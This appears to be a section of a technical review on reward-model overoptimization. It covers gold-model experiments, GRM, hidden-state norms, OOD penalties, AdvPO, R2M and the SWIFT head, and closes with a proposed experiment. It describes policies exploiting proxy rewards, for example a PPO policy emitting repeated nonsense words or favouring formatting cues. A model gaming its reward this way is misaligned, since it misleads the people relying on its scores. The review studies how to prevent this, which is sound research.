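Researchers fine-tuned the whole reward model in the best-known experiments that optimize a policy against a learned reward. These experiments show how overoptimization develops and what reduces it, but they are only indirect evidence about linear heads on frozen features. SWIFT is the closest test of such a head. It learned from correct and incorrect answers instead of human preferences, and it chose among at most 64 replies.

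### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

People can't label every reply a policy writes during training, so researchers usually use a model's labels instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this the standard design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the true reward. They used its labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all fully fine-tuned. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the replies with both the proxies and the gold model.

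The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose more slowly, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the standard formula for this divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 3.2 for 64 replies and 5.2 for 512. Two simple curves fitted the change in gold score well:

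$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The term $\alpha d$ grows in proportion to $d$, roughly as the true reward does in the Gaussian example when the head predicts it well. The other term represents overoptimization. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 replies. The score would return to its starting level at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million replies.

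Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it acted much like early stopping.

The models are now old, but later studies still use the design. Its main weakness is that the gold model also makes errors. If the proxy shares them, a policy can exploit them to score higher on both models, which will look like an improvement in the experiment.

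### Reward models that hold up better

Yang and colleagues used this design to test GRM, the reward model that keeps a text loss during fine-tuning. They trained all their reward models with LoRA on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Gemma 2B then generated up to 405 replies to each of 1,000 new prompts.

With reward models based on Mistral 7B, the replies GRM selected had a gold score 1.5 above the starting level, compared with 0.5 for those the ordinary fine-tuned model selected. For some of the other reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. The gold model is also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so the reward models based on Mistral 7B may share some of its errors, but this applies to both GRM and the ordinary model.

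The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with PPO, which Yang and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. The gold score soon began to fall for the other reward models but kept rising for GRM. GPT-4o compared the final policies trained with GRM and with the ordinary reward model on 100 prompts. When the reward models were based on Gemma, it preferred the GRM policy on 68 prompts and the other on 27. When they were based on Mistral, the counts were 73 and 21. A KL penalty would probably make the ordinary reward model look less fragile.

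A remedy can also help in best-of-N but fail in reinforcement learning. Taking the lowest score from three reward models helped in best-of-N, but a policy trained with PPO against the lowest of three scores answered a question about flying a kite with a long string of repeated nonsense words. Best-of-N chooses only among replies the original policy writes, which rarely include nonsense, but reinforcement learning can lead the policy to write text unlike anything in the training comparisons, where all three reward models may be wrong at once.

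Benchmark accuracy did not reliably predict how well a reward model would perform under optimization. Label smoothing had improved a Mistral-based reward model's RewardBench results. But in both the best-of-N and reinforcement learning experiments, reward models trained with label smoothing did worse than the other baselines, and their gold scores fell quickly.

Yang and colleagues included a frozen model in their accuracy comparisons but don't mention it when describing the optimization experiments. GRM's results therefore support fine-tuning with some protection of the features, but they don't show how a head on unchanged features would perform. A frozen model would have been especially informative in their test with 25% of the training labels reversed. GRM still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a marked decline, while most of the other reward models did worse than before. The small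 networks that Sun and colleagues trained on frozen features also coped well with wrong labels, but nobody optimized a policy against them in that comparison.

#### The length of the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization in fine-tuned reward models to the length of the hidden states. A linear score can be written as

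$$w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weight vector and the hidden state. Fine-tuning can widen a score gap by turning the two hidden states or by lengthening them. If it doubles the length of both without changing their angles, the gap doubles and the loss on a correctly ordered pair falls, although the model has learned nothing new about which reply is better. A new reply with an unusually long hidden state can then get an extreme score.

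Hong and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden-state vectors vary too much. They add a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero, which discourages extreme scores. In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the policy's replies on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark 40% shorter and raised its win rate by 7%.

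They define overoptimization as a reward model becoming more accurate on data like its training data but less accurate on new prompts or new writers. This is closer to poor transfer than to reward hacking, so the reinforcement learning result is more relevant here.

Freezing the language model rules out this failure because training can't lengthen the hidden states. Only $w$ can grow, which multiplies every score gap by the same factor. Best-of-N then picks the same replies, and in reinforcement learning doubling $w$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$. This gives some reason to expect extra robustness, but it needs testing because a frozen model's hidden states may still differ in length for reasons unrelated to quality.

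### Using a trained reward model's features to detect unusual replies

Two methods from the previous section keep a reward model fixed and use its hidden states to decide how far to trust its scores. In both, the reward model had already been trained on preferences, so its features are frozen only in that the method does not train them further.

Yu and colleagues tested their penalty for unfamiliar replies on three sets of reasoning problems. Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 replies to each problem, an existing reward model called OASST scored them, and the true reward was whether the selected reply was correct. They trained the network that detects unfamiliar replies only on Llama's replies to GSM8K training problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of replies, then the accuracy at 512.

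| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The reward model alone led to severe overoptimization. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult and mostly non-mathematical tasks, it almost never picked a correct answer from 512 candidates. Adding the penalty greatly reduced the decline, but accuracy still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

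The penalty alone does nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two. The penalty may therefore help mainly by picking typical answers, with the reward model's scores contributing little. On problems where the reward model is badly wrong, a rule that ignores its scores will do better.

Part of the benefit may also come from the format of the answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also left out the required marker before the final number. The low accuracy on MATH-500 points to a problem with format or grading too. The best result in the table is 13.6%, while Guo and colleagues found that the same model solved 39.0% of a sample of MATH problems with a single attempt. If the grading counted many correct answers as wrong because of how Llama wrote them, choosing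 typically formatted answers would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

The choice of features mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the detecting network to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's hidden states, the best accuracy on GSM8K at 512 replies was 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. Larger networks reproduced the hidden states with about half the error of smaller ones, but they reached only 78–80% accuracy, compared with 81–82%. When a network can reproduce almost any hidden state, its error doesn't distinguish unusual states from typical ones.

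#### Worst-case weights in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their worst-case method, AdvPO, in reinforcement learning, using a policy and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each. A 13-billion-parameter model provided the gold score. With ordinary PPO, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, on both Anthropic's conversations and Reddit summaries. With AdvPO, the gold score stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

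The uncertainty estimate rose along with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anything that grows during training will correlate with that gap. An ensemble of three smaller reward models provides a partial check. Its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap on the summaries, so the first estimate seems to reflect more than the number of training steps.

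Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on human comparisons, then had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting policies. The table gives the first-named method's win and loss percentages, leaving out ties. The reference replies are good answers that the objective uses as a baseline.

| Comparison | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference replies | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
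| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference replies | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |
| AdvPO vs. penalizing each reply | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Penalizing each reply vs. PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |

On the summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage comes from the reference replies. Its lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them. In ordinary PPO, the reference score doesn't depend on the policy, so subtracting it can't change which policy is best. The benefit there probably comes from steadier training. The references matter more in AdvPO because they keep the method from penalizing uncertainty about features that every reply shares.

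These results support using last-layer features to limit optimization. They don't compare frozen features with fine-tuned ones, because every method in the table starts from a fully trained reward model.

### Updating only the head while the policy trains

Another remedy is to keep updating the reward model as the policy's replies change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* does this with a partly frozen model. Its method, R2M, trains the scoring head and a small attention module that takes the policy's hidden states as input.

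R2M builds new training pairs without collecting new human labels. For each prompt, the policy generates several replies, and the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected replies. The loss also includes a term that spreads out the scores of each prompt's replies. One baseline updates only the head in this way, without using the policy's hidden states. It is the closest of these experiments to training a linear head during reinforcement learning.

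The table shows win rates after reinforcement learning with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. The dialogue results are AlpacaEval 2 win rates corrected for reply length.

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Qwen 2.5 3B, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Whole model trained further beforehand | 30.5% | 22.8% | 67.3% |
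| Head updated during training | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head helped slightly on dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries by more than eight points. The paper's description of this baseline as better than ordinary reinforcement learning is true only for dialogue. Further training the whole reward model beforehand lowered the summary results by about as much, so the drop isn't specific to updating the head.

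There is a good reason to expect trouble when a head learns from its own scores. In the Gaussian example, the true weights were $(1, -0.5)$ and the learned weights $(1, 0.5)$. When a head with weights $w$ picks its highest- and lowest-scoring replies, the average difference between them points in the direction

$$\Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the second feature has a standard deviation of 2, this direction is $(1,\; 0.5 \times 4) = (1, 2)$. Training on such pairs therefore pulls the head toward the second feature, which it already overvalues. Adding a fifth of this vector changes the weights to $(1.2, 0.9)$. Before the update, choosing the highest-scoring reply had no effect on the true reward on average. Afterwards it makes the reply worse. The head has become more confident without learning anything about what people prefer.

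R2M avoids at least part of this problem because the policy's hidden states add new information. With Llama 3 8B, replacing those states with random noise lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% achieved with a fixed reward model. After training, R2M ranked 77–79% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 72% for the original reward model.

The paper also presents R2M's higher reward scores during training as a sign of better optimization. The scores are weak evidence of this because the reward model changes along with the policy and its loss encourages larger differences between scores. The win rates are more convincing, although they measure quality only at the end of training, so they can't show whether it was higher earlier.

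The results don't favor a simple frozen head. The version that updates only the head performs worse, and both versions start from a reward model already trained on a large set of preferences.

### A head on the generator's own hidden states

SWIFT, the small gated head by Guo and colleagues, generally kept improving as the number of answers grew. The table compares SWIFT with Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, before and after Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus on the same generated solutions. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA-RAT contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

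| Problems and generator | Scoring model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | SWIFT | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| (single answer: 47.2%) | Fine-tuned Eurus | 51.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% |
| | Original Eurus | 50.8% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | SWIFT | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| (single answer: 56.6%) | Fine-tuned Eurus | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
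| | Original Eurus | 48.4% | 34.6% | 27.2% |

The original Eurus showed overoptimization on AQuA-RAT, where its choice from 64 answers was right less than half as often as a single random answer. Fine-tuning removed that decline, but accuracy still rose little beyond four answers. Averaged over three generators, going from 4 to 64 answers on MATH raised accuracy by 5.3 points with SWIFT and 1.7 with the fine-tuned Eurus. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Eurus gained slightly more than SWIFT, 4.4 points compared with 3.7.

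SWIFT's advantage over Eurus can't be credited to its use of a head on frozen features. Eurus was fine-tuned on the same data, but other differences between the methods could explain the result. Eurus receives only the text of an answer and has to infer from it where the generator went wrong, while SWIFT receives the generator's internal states. The two methods also use different losses, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus with a very small LoRA update.

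A correctness label can also reward something simpler than sound reasoning. The prompts instructed the generator to box its final answer, and the AQuA-RAT prompt stated that an unboxed answer would count as wrong. Replies were also limited to 1,024 tokens. SWIFT gave especially high or low values to words such as "answer" and "boxed", and to the marker that ends a reply. It may therefore have learned partly to recognize unfinished or badly formatted solutions. Recognizing them is useful for best-of-N, but it is easier than judging whether a proof is right.

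Reinforcement learning would raise a further problem for this design. SWIFT needs separate training for each generator because it takes that generator's hidden states as input. Training a policy changes its hidden states, so the head would soon receive features it wasn't trained on. A developer could avoid this by running the policy's replies through a frozen copy of the original model, but this would require an extra pass through the model.

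### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains policies against both a linear head on a frozen, general-purpose language model and a reward model fine-tuned on the same human comparisons. *OR Else* optimized policies against a small neural network on frozen features but had no fine-tuned reward model for comparison.

In a good test, researchers would use one language model and one set of comparisons labelled by a gold model to train a linear head, a small neural network on the same frozen features, an ordinary fine-tuned reward model, and GRM. They would then optimize the same initial policy against each, using best-of-N with at least 512 replies and reinforcement learning with several strengths of KL penalty. Each reward model's scores should have the same variance on the initial policy's replies, because otherwise the same KL coefficient $\beta$ would constrain some policies more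 than others. The gold model should come from a different model family than the proxies, and people should judge a sample of the replies in case the policies have learned to exploit the gold model.

A less accurate head will gain less from optimization even if it isn't especially easy to hack, so the analysis has to separate the two effects. If the proxy and gold scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly is

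$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

and best-of-N raises the gold score by $\rho\, m_N$ standard deviations, with $m_N$ as in the Gaussian example. Suppose the frozen head orders 64% of pairs correctly and the fine-tuned model 72%, roughly as in Yang and colleagues' largest accuracy test. The correlations are then about 0.43 and 0.64, so best-of-100 should gain about 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations. If the frozen head gains 1.1, it is simply less accurate. If the fine-tuned model gains much less than 1.6, it has lost accuracy among the highest-scoring replies, which is where overoptimization does its damage.

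A simpler check is to train another fine-tuned model on fewer comparisons, so that its accuracy matches the frozen head's, and then optimize against each. Any remaining difference in the results would be better evidence about the effect of freezing.

Refitting the head can also help explain a failure. Once the gold score starts to fall, the researchers can label some of the policy's latest replies with the gold model and refit the head on the same frozen features. If the new head ranks other replies from that policy well, the features were adequate and the original comparisons left some weights poorly constrained. More comparisons that constrain those weights would fix the problem. If the new head ranks the replies badly even with plenty of new labels, a weighted sum of those features can't express what makes some replies better, and the developer needs a different head or different features.
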